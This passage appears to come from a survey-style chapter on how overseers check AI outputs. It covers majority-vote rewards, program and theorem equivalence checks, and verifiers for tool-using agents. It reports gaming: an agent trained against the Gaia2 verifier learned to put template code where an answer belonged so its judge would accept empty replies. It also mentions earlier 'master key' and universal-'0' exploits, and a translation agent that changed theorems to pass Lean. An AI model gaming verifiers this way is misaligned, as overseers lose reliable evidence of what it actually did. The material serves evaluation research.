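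Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign in how often the winning answer to a problem changes from one step to the next, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer. This rate is high while several answers compete and drops when one takes over, before accuracy visibly falls. Their method reduces the reward while the winner is unstable, gives a small reward to frequent runners-up, and skips many updates on problems where one answer has taken over after competing with others. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on four test sets from 24.1% to 29.2%.

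### When wrong votes cancel out

Given these failures, majority-vote training works surprisingly often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from every problem in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage, and the harm depends on whether many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

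Let B be the number of problems in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors of two problems, where 0 means unrelated directions, and ρ the same quantity for the updates that true answers would give. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct contribution, the size R of the misdirected part, relative to the correct update, is given by

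R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 for one model on problems with a correct majority. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, so R is 0.21 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 for 10,000, and it keeps falling as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the correct updates, they grow as fast as the signal, so R is 0.35 for 256 problems and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

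In five models from two families, errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers (a cosine of 1, within the margin of error). Inverting a random 20% of the true rewards did not change this direction. Inverting 20% by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule inverted 31%, the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

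Random errors shrink the average update by a factor of 1 − 2ε, which is the formula for uniform errors with f and m both equal to ε. The master key, the rewarded style of formatting and the universal "0" described earlier in this section all break the assumption that errors are uniform, because they favour the same behaviour on every problem.

Two rewards can push a model in matching directions at each step and still produce models that aren't equally good. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with voting and once with true answers, and tested both versions on MATH-500. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably. The errors also accumulated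 over successive steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Differences in experimental conditions explain much of the disagreement with the less favourable studies. Each step in Wilson and colleagues' run used 256 problems from a pool of about 29,000, so 20 steps covered less than a fifth of the pool. The runs that collapsed or stalled were longer and repeated a small set of problems many times, which gives a wrong consensus time to form. Wilson and colleagues expect their result to fail in that situation, and also when the same misconception affects a model's answers to many questions.

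The starting model also matters. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, from the family that did best in the other studies. Rahman and colleagues got Llama-3.2-3B to improve with majority votes only after fine-tuning it on worked reasoning, and it improved most with additional mathematical pretraining. Majority votes are therefore most trustworthy in short runs on fresh and varied problems, with a model that is already often right. A developer who trains for longer needs at least a small set of questions with known answers, because agreement rises whether the model is converging on correct answers or on "0".

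## Same behaviour and same theorem: programs and formal statements

Computers can run programs and check formal proofs, so an overseer of code or formal mathematics can often rely on something firmer than a judge's opinion or a majority vote. But these checks rarely settle exactly what the overseer wants to know. Tests show only that two programs agree on the inputs tested. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses what its writer meant.

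### What counts as the same behaviour

Two programs are equivalent if they return the same output for every valid input. What counts as output, and which inputs are valid, depends on what the programs are for. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, collected 2,400 pairs of programs and needed four definitions to label them:

| Programs | Equivalent if | Differences that do not matter |
|---|---|---|
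| C programs, before and after a compiler removes code | their variables hold the same values at every corresponding point | the missing lines themselves |
| Programs for graphics processors, written in CUDA | they compute the same mathematical result | rounding errors and intermediate values |
| Assembly code | they leave the same values in the specified output registers | other registers and memory |
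| Solutions to contest problems | they print the same output for every input the problem allows | behaviour on any other input |

The CUDA definition has to be lenient because the order of additions affects how a computer rounds the total. If a program splits a long sum among many processors, its result will often differ from the original's in the last digits. Under the much stricter definition for C programs, two programs that print the same result can still count as different if one changes a variable that the other leaves alone.

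Whether two programs count as equivalent can also depend on running time. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) takes its programs from programming contests, whose automatic graders reject any solution that takes too long or uses too much memory. A slow solution and a fast one can therefore count as different even if they would eventually return the same answers. Someone checking that a faster version of a program still gives the old results would want the two versions to count as equivalent.

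No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, one can write a second program that runs P on x, discards the result and returns 0. That program is equivalent to one that returns 0 immediately if and only if P stops on x. Overseers therefore rely on partial methods, which work for some pairs or give a limited guarantee.

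### Tests that miss differences

The most common partial method is to run tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI tool a bug report from a real Python project and accepts the tool's patch if certain tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the accepted patches of three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. The benchmark ran only the test files that the project's developers had changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

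For the rest, they built a program called PatchDiff, which compares the tool's patch with the developers' own. It finds functions that the patches could affect and asks a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. On average, 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patch on such a test.

One case came from SymPy, the algebra library that some mathematics verifiers use. Users who had switched off automatic evaluation could not create a point with ordinary coordinates, because a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly raised an error. The developers corrected the check, while the tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. Both patches remove the false error, but the tool's also lets users create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the library is supposed to forbid. The benchmark did not test imaginary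 coordinates.

A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, because bug reports seldom specify every detail. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' reported success rates by about six percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because PatchDiff finds a difference only if the small model it uses, GPT-4o-mini, writes a test that reveals it.

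Accepting every patch that passes the tests causes false merges, but requiring the same behaviour as the developers' patch would probably reject many acceptable repairs. PatchDiff is therefore more useful for choosing which patches a person should review, and for adding tests to the benchmark that expose real errors.

### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing replaces handwritten tests with a large number of generated inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to check whether language models can rewrite code without changing what it does. They asked six models to speed up or simplify 364 Python programs. Each program came with a description of its valid inputs, which GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked. A fuzzer then generated 1,000 or 2,000 inputs that fitted the description.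 The checker ran the original and rewritten programs on each input and declared them non-equivalent at the first mismatch.

The models' rewrites changed the program's behaviour 19% to 35% of the time, depending on the model. Simplifying a program broke it about as often as speeding it up. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 passed every test that came with the original program. The tests missed 22.4% of the faulty rewrites in the dataset with 21 tests per problem, about the same as the 21.7% missed in the dataset with three. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may break fewer programs, but developers still use these datasets and their tests.

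A mismatch on a valid input proves that two programs differ, but agreement on 2,000 inputs doesn't prove them equivalent. If the programs differ on a share p of the valid inputs, n inputs chosen at random all miss the difference with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Fuzzing with 2,000 random inputs has a 14% chance of missing a difference that affects one input in 1,000, and a 99.8% chance of missing one that affects one in a million. Many fuzzers do better by favouring inputs that exercise new parts of the code. Even so, fuzzing gives weak protection against code that a model has written to misbehave on one particular input.

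### How well models judge programs

An overseer can also ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. In the *EquiBench* tests of early 2025, the best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, judged 78.0% of the program pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The easiest pairs differed only in their variable names, and the best model got 91.5% of those right.

Models did much worse on equivalent programs that a compiler had heavily restructured. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It also made the opposite mistake. After it had correctly judged a CUDA program equivalent to its faster version, the researchers deleted a line that makes threads wait for one another, so the threads could read data before it was ready. The model still called the programs equivalent, and changed its verdict only after a hint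 about the missing line.

Strong models have since become nearly perfect at judging small mechanical edits. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable, adding code that never runs, or swapping plus and minus signs. The best model, Qwen3-235B, correctly judged equivalence for 99.7% of the program pairs.

Equivalence is harder to judge when different people wrote the programs independently, because equivalent programs may look nothing alike. Sun and colleagues built a dataset of such programs, PolyHuman, from contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. They treated two solutions that passed all the tests as equivalent, and a passing and a failing solution as non-equivalent. The best of the nine models they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 97% on an older set of short programs with mechanical edits and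 91% on longer programs with renamed variables. On PolyHuman's Python pairs it averaged 87%.

That average doesn't show the model's bias, and other models are far more biased. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on Python pairs for five of the models.

| Model | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50% | 71% |
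| CodeLlama-13B | 30% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% |

Mistral-7B labels nearly every pair equivalent, so it scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. CodeLlama-13B scores about the same, but its errors are mostly false splits (equivalent pairs labelled non-equivalent), while Mistral-7B's are almost all false merges (non-equivalent pairs labelled equivalent). A developer who saw only the overall accuracy would miss this difference.

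o4-mini made more of both kinds of error on harder problems. From the easiest contest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it recognised fell from 83% to 54%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33%. The second trend matters more for oversight, since people most need help with hard problems. When the researchers gave the model 900 pairs three times each, it also changed its verdict on 18% of them.

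The researchers examined 72 pairs on which o4-mini had repeatedly disagreed with the label, and found that the model was right in 17 of them. In four, one of the passing programs failed on an input that the contest's tests had missed. In the other 13, the problem allowed more than one correct output. If a problem asks for any shortest route between two towns, for example, two correct programs may print different routes, in which case they are not equivalent.

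In the largest group of genuine errors, 21 of 55, o4-mini recognised what both programs were trying to do but didn't follow details of execution, such as how a variable changed inside a loop. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, each got many of o4-mini's 81 failures right, but all three models got 24 of them wrong. The researchers ran the newer models only on those 81 failures, so the models' overall accuracy on PolyHuman is unknown.

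### What a checkable proof adds

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as that the two programs look alike. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to call a pair equivalent if the code was similar, even after they accounted for difficulty, length, language and the correct answer. *SCRBench* gives more direct evidence. Mistral-Small-24B gave the right verdict on 94.7% of the pairs, but when told that two programs differed and given a list of nine kinds of change, it picked the one responsible for the difference only 54.4% of the time. It usually succeeded when that was the only change, but not when harmless changes surrounded it.

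An overseer can instead require a proof that a program can check. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked models for proofs built from claims of the form

C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

Here C and D are fragments of the two programs, and Φ and Φ′ are relations between the values of their variables. The claim is that if C and D start with values related by Φ, then either both run forever or both stop with values related by Φ′. For whole programs, Φ usually makes the inputs equal and Φ′ makes the results equal. The model has to divide the programs into fragments and supply the relations that hold at the points between them. A checker tests each claim and tests whether the claims fit together. For a loop, the model must find an invariant, a relation that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves.

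The researchers illustrate this with a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the original program starts with x and y at 0 and updates them repeatedly, counting the updates until the values grow too large. A faster version stores x² and y² for reuse, and computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². It also resets x and y at the start of each pixel, whereas the original resets them at the end of the previous one.

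Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two programs equivalent, but its written argument falsely assumed that x and y were the same in both programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. At the start of the second pass in one run, x is 0 in the original program but still 5 in the faster version. In its formal proof, Opus used an invariant that treats the time before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last pixel as separate cases. The checker rejects the proof if this invariant is replaced with the false assumption.

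The researchers tested five recent models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs, 100 in each of two small programming languages invented for the test. Both languages use unfamiliar symbols, and one also inverts conditions, so that a loop continues while its condition is false.

| Model | Right verdicts (of 200) | Proofs accepted without feedback (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 200 | 188 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 194 | 80 |
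| Claude Opus 5.5 | 182 | 109 |
| GLM-5.3 | 173 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 157 | 81 |

In each language, every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs, while the share of accepted proofs ranged from 36% to 94%. Qwen was second best at verdicts and worst at proofs. Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would score 100% on verdicts, and the test could not show whether models wrongly judge different items to be equivalent.

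A failed proof doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the programs. The checker rejected 436 first proofs, 170 of them because they broke the required format and could not be read. When the models could revise their proofs in response to error messages, acceptance rose from 56% to 80% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus.

Accepted proofs also differ in how much they prove. A model may state a claim as an assumption and leave an automatic solver, cvc5, to check it. On the 146 pairs for which both Sol and Luna eventually had an accepted proof, such assumptions covered 7% of the code in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. The solver checks loops only for a limited number of passes, so it could approve an assumption that fails on a later pass. A proof that uses invariants to reason about its loops does not have this weakness. The benchmark's "equivalent" labels come from the same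 kind of limited check as the solver's.

For an overseer, the main attraction is that the model does the hard work of writing the proof and a simple program can check it. Nobody has to trust the model's opinion of its own proof, which can be wrong. When asked to judge individual claims from their proofs, the models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time but accepted 27 of the 411 claims it had refuted. So far, the method has worked only in tiny languages with whole numbers, branches and loops, which lack many features of real software.

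### When two formal statements say the same thing

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem matches what its author intended. If a model is asked for a theorem about all groups but states it only for commutative groups, Lean will accept a valid proof of this easier theorem.

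Such errors are common when models translate mathematics into Lean. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave an agent based on GPT-5.2 the text of 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but two judge models rated only 57.7% as faithful to the text. Human reviewers confirmed most of this gap, finding translation errors in 23.8% of all the statements. The agent could revise its work using Lean's error messages, and some of its revisions fixed the Lean error by changing the theorem.

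An overseer can compare a new formal statement with a reference version that a person has already checked. The natural test, proving that each statement implies the other, is far too loose, because any two proved theorems are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can assume the first, never use it, and cite the known proof of the second. The other direction works the same way. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem.

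This problem gets worse as provers improve. A prover strong enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem will also prove it equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, while a weaker one gives the right verdict only because it can't find the proof.

At the other extreme, Lean can test whether two statements become identical after expanding all definitions and doing the calculations. This test matches 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, but it is too strict because it does not match x + y = z with y + x = z. A useful test has to lie between these two extremes.

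### Restricting the proof: BEq

BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence, still requires a proof in each direction but limits how the prover may find it. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the strictest version. Lean takes the first statement as given, and a single command searches the library and the assumptions for something that directly proves the second. The proof must use the first statement. The program then swaps the two statements and repeats the search.

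BEq has been used as a reward for training a model to translate mathematics into Lean, and also for voting. In the voting method, a model generates 16 formal statements for each problem, the statements that BEq matches are grouped, and one is chosen from the largest group. On one benchmark, voting raised the accuracy of a model other than the one trained with BEq from 35.1% to 45.9%, as measured by BEq itself. Because BEq's search is limited, it may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. The groups can therefore depend on which statements the program compares, as can clusters based on two-way entailment.

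BEq+, a later version of BEq, uses fixed search strategies instead of the language model that some versions use. Li and colleagues describe two ways it can still go wrong. A search command may prove the goal from the library without using the other statement. A proof may also mention the other statement without needing it, so checking that the statement's name appears in the proof is not enough.

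Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on 50 pairs of unrelated but easily proved statements, and it accepted 94% to 96% of them. Such pairs are rare among real translations. Of 2,236 ordinary pairs that people had labelled non-equivalent, BEq+ accepted only two, but it accepted 16 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, helped with the search. A developer who upgraded the prover to improve grading would get more matches but also more false merges.

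### Restricting the steps: SemantEq

*SemantEq* specifies in advance which steps may turn one statement into another. There are four kinds:

- rearranging the logic, for example by putting the hypotheses in a different order
- rewriting part of the statement with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, such as x + y = y + x
- changing variables, either by adding an unused one or by replacing one with a specific value
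- weakening the statement, for example by adding a hypothesis or dropping part of the conclusion

Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. The return chain is necessary because steps of the last two kinds can lose information. For example, adding a hypothesis can turn a theorem about all groups into one about commutative groups, but no allowed step simply removes that hypothesis. Li and colleagues prove that this definition gives an equivalence relation and that equivalent statements imply each other.

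The definition doesn't exclude every bad match. Some library equations hold only under certain conditions, and if the library can prove those conditions, the equations can let a proof link unrelated theorems. The researchers therefore added audits that inspect the full proof Lean has checked, not just the commands that produced it. In one audit, the program repeats the accepted steps without the other statement. If the steps still prove the goal, the other statement contributed nothing and the program rejects the match.

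To compare this with BEq+, they used 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a dataset in which people labelled translations as faithful or not. They report results for both the original labels and their own revised version.

| Labels | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Original | SemantEq search | 100% | 51.4% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq search | 100% | 65.6% |

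The revision changed 102 labels, all from equivalent to non-equivalent. The researchers rechecked 88 of them because their own programs had not accepted the pair in both directions, which favours their method. But SemantEq is slightly ahead under both sets of labels, and an independent review by Yu and colleagues suggests that the original labels were too generous. They rejected 340 of the dataset's 1,127 "equivalent" labels, often because a translation had changed the assumptions or the kind of number involved. One pair states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, but one version covers only natural numbers and the other covers all integers. Whether these are the same theorem is partly a matter of taste, so no method can agree perfectly with every set of labels.

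Even under the revised labels, the search misses a third of the equivalent pairs. Giving it nearly nine times as much computing added at most three matches. Many of the missing proofs need a step the search cannot take, such as constructing a new mathematical object. Li and colleagues therefore let a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the proofs, and used the audits only to decide which to accept.

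This combination accepted 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs and none of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The search alone accepted 65.4% of the equivalent pairs. The audits were essential because, when the prompt asked only for proofs that Lean would accept, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs. If the standard for acceptance stays fixed, a stronger prover can find more true matches without making the test looser. This is the opposite of what happened with BEq+, but the evidence comes from one model and a small set of pairs.

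Yu and colleagues propose a stricter rule that compares the hypotheses of the two statements with each other and their conclusions with each other. If there are no hypotheses, it compares the two sides of an equation or inequality separately. It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs that BEq+ had wrongly accepted. But it treats a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different, and it rejected about 32% of the pairs that the researchers considered the same.

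### Language-model judges of formal statements

Most new mathematics has no trusted formal version, so BEq and SemantEq have nothing to compare a translation with. Instead, an overseer has to ask a model whether the formal statement matches the ordinary text. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule's verdict matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. LeanScorer, an earlier method that has a model score each part of a statement and then combines the scores, matched it on 45.

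Judges recognise more rewordings than proof-based methods do, but they can overlook small changes. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, LeanScorer accepted 81% of the pairs that the researchers considered the same, compared with 61% for the standard BEq+. It also rejected nearly all unrelated pairs. But when the researchers altered a statement's meaning with one small change, such as requiring a group to be commutative, LeanScorer accepted 42% of the results. The unchanged parts scored well enough to outweigh the wrong one.

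The two approaches can therefore check each other, within limits. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations of the same statements, all of which their judges had accepted. BEq proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. It found no proof for the other 70, which does not show that they differ.

Judges can also fall behind the models they grade. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review classed only four of them as translation errors. The reviewers were Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they may have been too lenient. Still, Lean proofs showed that nine pairs of statements to which GPT-5.2 had given different grades were equivalent, which supports the view that many of the rejections were wrong. As the newer models made fewer mistakes, false splits came to make up most of the judge's rejections.

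False splits are especially harmful when a model keeps revising its work until every check passes. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) prove in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* that such a loop can turn a correct first draft into a wrong result only if some check wrongly rejects the draft. An error introduced in revision may then persist because no check covers the part that changed, or because the checks that cover it miss the error. It can also persist if the loop keeps any revision that brings the code closer to compiling, even when a judge warns that the meaning has changed.

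## Same action: comparing what agents do

An overseer usually has to compare agents' real-world actions from records of which tools each agent called, with what arguments, and what state it left behind. It can check whether two programs are equivalent by running both again on new inputs, but it can rarely rerun real-world actions, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone.

### Four standards

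Overseers use at least four standards for calling two actions, or two whole runs, the same:

- **Same call:** the agents used the same tool with the same arguments.
- **Same sub-goal:** the steps serve the same purpose, such as finding a customer's order.
- **Same final state:** the database, files or settings end up identical, however the agents got there.
- **Same side effects:** the runs also match in what they caused along the way, including things the final state does not record.

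Suppose a user asks an agent to share a salary spreadsheet with the finance director. In one run, the agent does just that. In another, it shares the file with the whole company, notices the mistake an hour later, revokes access and shares the file with the director. Both runs end with the same people having access, but in the second, anyone in the company could have copied the salaries.

Suppose a user wants the time limit in a settings file raised from 30 to 60 seconds. One agent opens the file with an editing tool and changes the number. Another runs a terminal command that replaces the text. The resulting files are identical, and nothing else has changed.

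| Standard | Spreadsheet: shared correctly, or widely and then corrected | Settings file: editing tool, or terminal command |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | different | different |
| Same sub-goal | same | same |
| Same final state | same | same |
| Same side effects | different | same |

For most purposes, the two edits should count as the same action and the two ways of sharing the spreadsheet as different ones. Only the last standard produces both results, but it is the hardest to apply because a database seldom records who read a file while they had access to it.

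### The Gaia2 verifier

One practical compromise is to check every change an agent makes instead of only the final state. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, chat and a calendar. For each task, annotators wrote a reference solution, the shortest list of write actions that completes it. A write action changes something, for example by sending a message. The verifier ignores read actions, which only look things up, because there are many good ways to search for information.

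The verifier first counts how often the agent used each write tool, and rejects the run if the counts differ from those in the reference. It then goes through the reference actions and tries to match each one with an action by the agent that it has not already matched. A match has to pass several checks:

- **Exact checks** cover arguments that allow no variation. If the task is to reply to an email, the agent must have replied to the email with the right identification number.
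- **Judged checks** cover free text, such as the body of the reply. A language model sees the user's task, both versions of the text and guidelines for that tool, and decides whether the two are equivalent.
- **Order** matters only where one action depends on another. If A and B both depend on C, the agent may do them in either order, provided that C comes first.
- **Timing** matters in some tasks, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

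If any reference action remains unmatched, the run fails.

This verifier would reject the run that exposed the salaries, because the agent shared the file twice and withdrew access once, which is the wrong number of times for each action. Froger and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. A comparison of final states could not distinguish this from adding the event correctly the first time, and they note that the difference can matter for safety.

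The drawback is that the verifier never treats two different write actions as equivalent. An agent that sends a text with the Messages app fails if the reference used the Chats app, even if the right person gets the right message. The annotators tried to avoid this by writing tasks that leave little room for choice. That works for a benchmark, but users seldom specify real tasks so precisely.

### How an agent exploited the judged checks

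Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as the training reward, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only write action in these tasks is the message that tells the user the answer, so the checks on counts and order can catch almost nothing and the reward depends on the judge.

In one task, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. The agent wrote that it had found the most common contact, but put long template code with nested conditions where the name should have been. The judge accepted the message as equivalent to the reference even though it contained no answer. As training went on, the agent wrote increasingly complex code of this kind. Like the master keys described earlier, this trick does not depend on the question.

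The researchers fixed this by adding another judged check, which assesses a message's style and is the same for every task. This stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments. A style check can reject code where an answer should be, but it can't detect when a fluent message names the wrong contact, so the original judge still has to catch that error.

To test the verifier, its designers altered the reference actions in ways that should either leave the verdict unchanged or turn it into a rejection. For example, the verifier might be expected to accept a reworded email but reject a reply to a different email. They then checked its verdicts on the original and altered versions. Such tests are quick enough to repeat after every change to the verifier. But as Froger and colleagues acknowledge, they cover only behaviour that the designers anticipated, and the altered runs may not resemble anything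 a real agent would do. Designers would probably not think to test, for example, an action that replaces a contact's name with a page of template code.

The researchers therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The table compares the verifier with a simpler one that gave the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
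|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Almost half of the runs that the language model accepted on its own were failures. Splitting the comparison into small checks, most of which need no judgement, evidently helps a lot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the verifier's precision was 0.98 and recall 0.89, slightly lower than with Llama, for which the researchers had tuned the prompts. These figures are for runs by various models on the benchmark, and don't show how well the verifier would work against a model trained to get past it.

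### How often benchmark verdicts are wrong

Other benchmarks for agents that call tools have less reliable verifiers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts read 496 full runs from four of these benchmarks and decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it decides | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
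|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | compares databases and checks the agent's messages | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | a language model checks the answer against reference claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | compares tool calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | a language model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

The usual problem with benchmarks that compared states was that they compared too much. BFCL rejected some runs over punctuation or fields unrelated to the task. It also stopped some runs before the agent could correct an error with a later action. But many of its state mismatches were real failures, such as the agent leaving out a required action.

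On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were false splits. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent cancelled the right reservations and correctly answered $708. The verifier accepted the final database and all five tool calls, but failed the run because the agent's message did not contain the string "1628", which was the total with the cancelled flights included.

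Comparing final states can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In another τ²-Bench task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database matched the reference, in which nothing had changed. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false merge. The example is inconclusive, because an unchanged reference may mean the task's designers thought the shop's policy ruled out the return.

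For every task, LiveMCPBench uses one language model call to write the criteria for success and another to apply them, so a task's criteria can change from one evaluation to the next. The same agent scored between 57.9% and 76.8% across 23 full repetitions. Some of this variation comes from the agent, which also behaved differently each time, and the researchers did not measure its effect separately from that of the changing criteria.

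The overall rate of 18.5% is rough. The researchers tested only one agent on each benchmark, and the experts spent about 11 minutes per run in total, which isn't long for three people to read a full record. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so the researchers had a reason to look for faults in the others. The paper lists the flight example under retail, which suggests some carelessness. Still, anyone can check the arithmetic behind the $708, and even the lowest rate in the table is larger than many differences between models on a leaderboard.

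### Same outcome in repeated runs

When there is no reference solution, an overseer can have the agent attempt the task several times and compare the attempts, much as semantic entropy compares several answers to one question. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, have a language model read two complete runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome. The trajectory equivalence rate of a run F is the share of m repeated runs F₁ to Fₘ that the judge considers equivalent to it:

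TER(F) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[F ≡ Fⱼ]

With the three repetitions that they used, the rate can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Two runs count as equivalent here if they reach the same final state and give the user the same answer. The prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in wording, tool-call order and extra lookups, and to count a change that the agent later reverses "only by its end result". Under this rule, the two ways of sharing the salary spreadsheet are equivalent. The rule is reasonable for Bouchard and Chauhan, who want to predict whether a run will pass a benchmark that mostly checks final outcomes, but a monitor looking for harm would need a different prompt.

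The researchers checked the judge against τ²-Bench's databases for retail and airline tasks. They counted two runs as equivalent if both reached the correct final state, and as different if only one did. On 1,365 such pairs, the judge had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93. The test left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check doesn't show whether they failed in the same way. These made up 46% of all pairs the judge compared on the three τ²-Bench datasets.

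Across the same datasets, the judge called runs equivalent in 95% of pairs where both succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded. Many of the equivalent verdicts in that last group were probably false merges, but given the audit's findings, the benchmark may have mis-scored one of the runs in some of those pairs.

The rate often predicted success, but not always. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, a successful run had a higher rate than a failed one 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.868). For GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.342, which is worse than chance. That model succeeded on only 11% of the tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other, and an agent that fails the same way every time looks consistent.

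A much cruder measure did about as well. It divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run looks up an order, cancels it and messages the user, and another only looks it up and messages the user, the score is 2/3. The measure ignores arguments, so it doesn't show whether an agent cancelled the right order, yet it and the judged rate were most often the best of the six measures of consistency. Predicting success evidently doesn't require an accurate verdict on whether two particular runs are equivalent.

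### Verdicts on pairs of tool calls

Comparing whole runs gives no information about where they diverge. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare two runs step by step, using the entailment test that other researchers use to group answers by meaning. GPT-4.1 labels each pair of actions, and the distance between actions a and b is

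- d(a, b) = 0 if each entails the other
- d(a, b) = 1 if either contradicts the other
- d(a, b) = 0.5 otherwise

The divergence of two runs is the sum of these distances, with later steps counting for less:

D = Σₜ 0.8ᵗ · d(aₜ, bₜ), starting from t = 0

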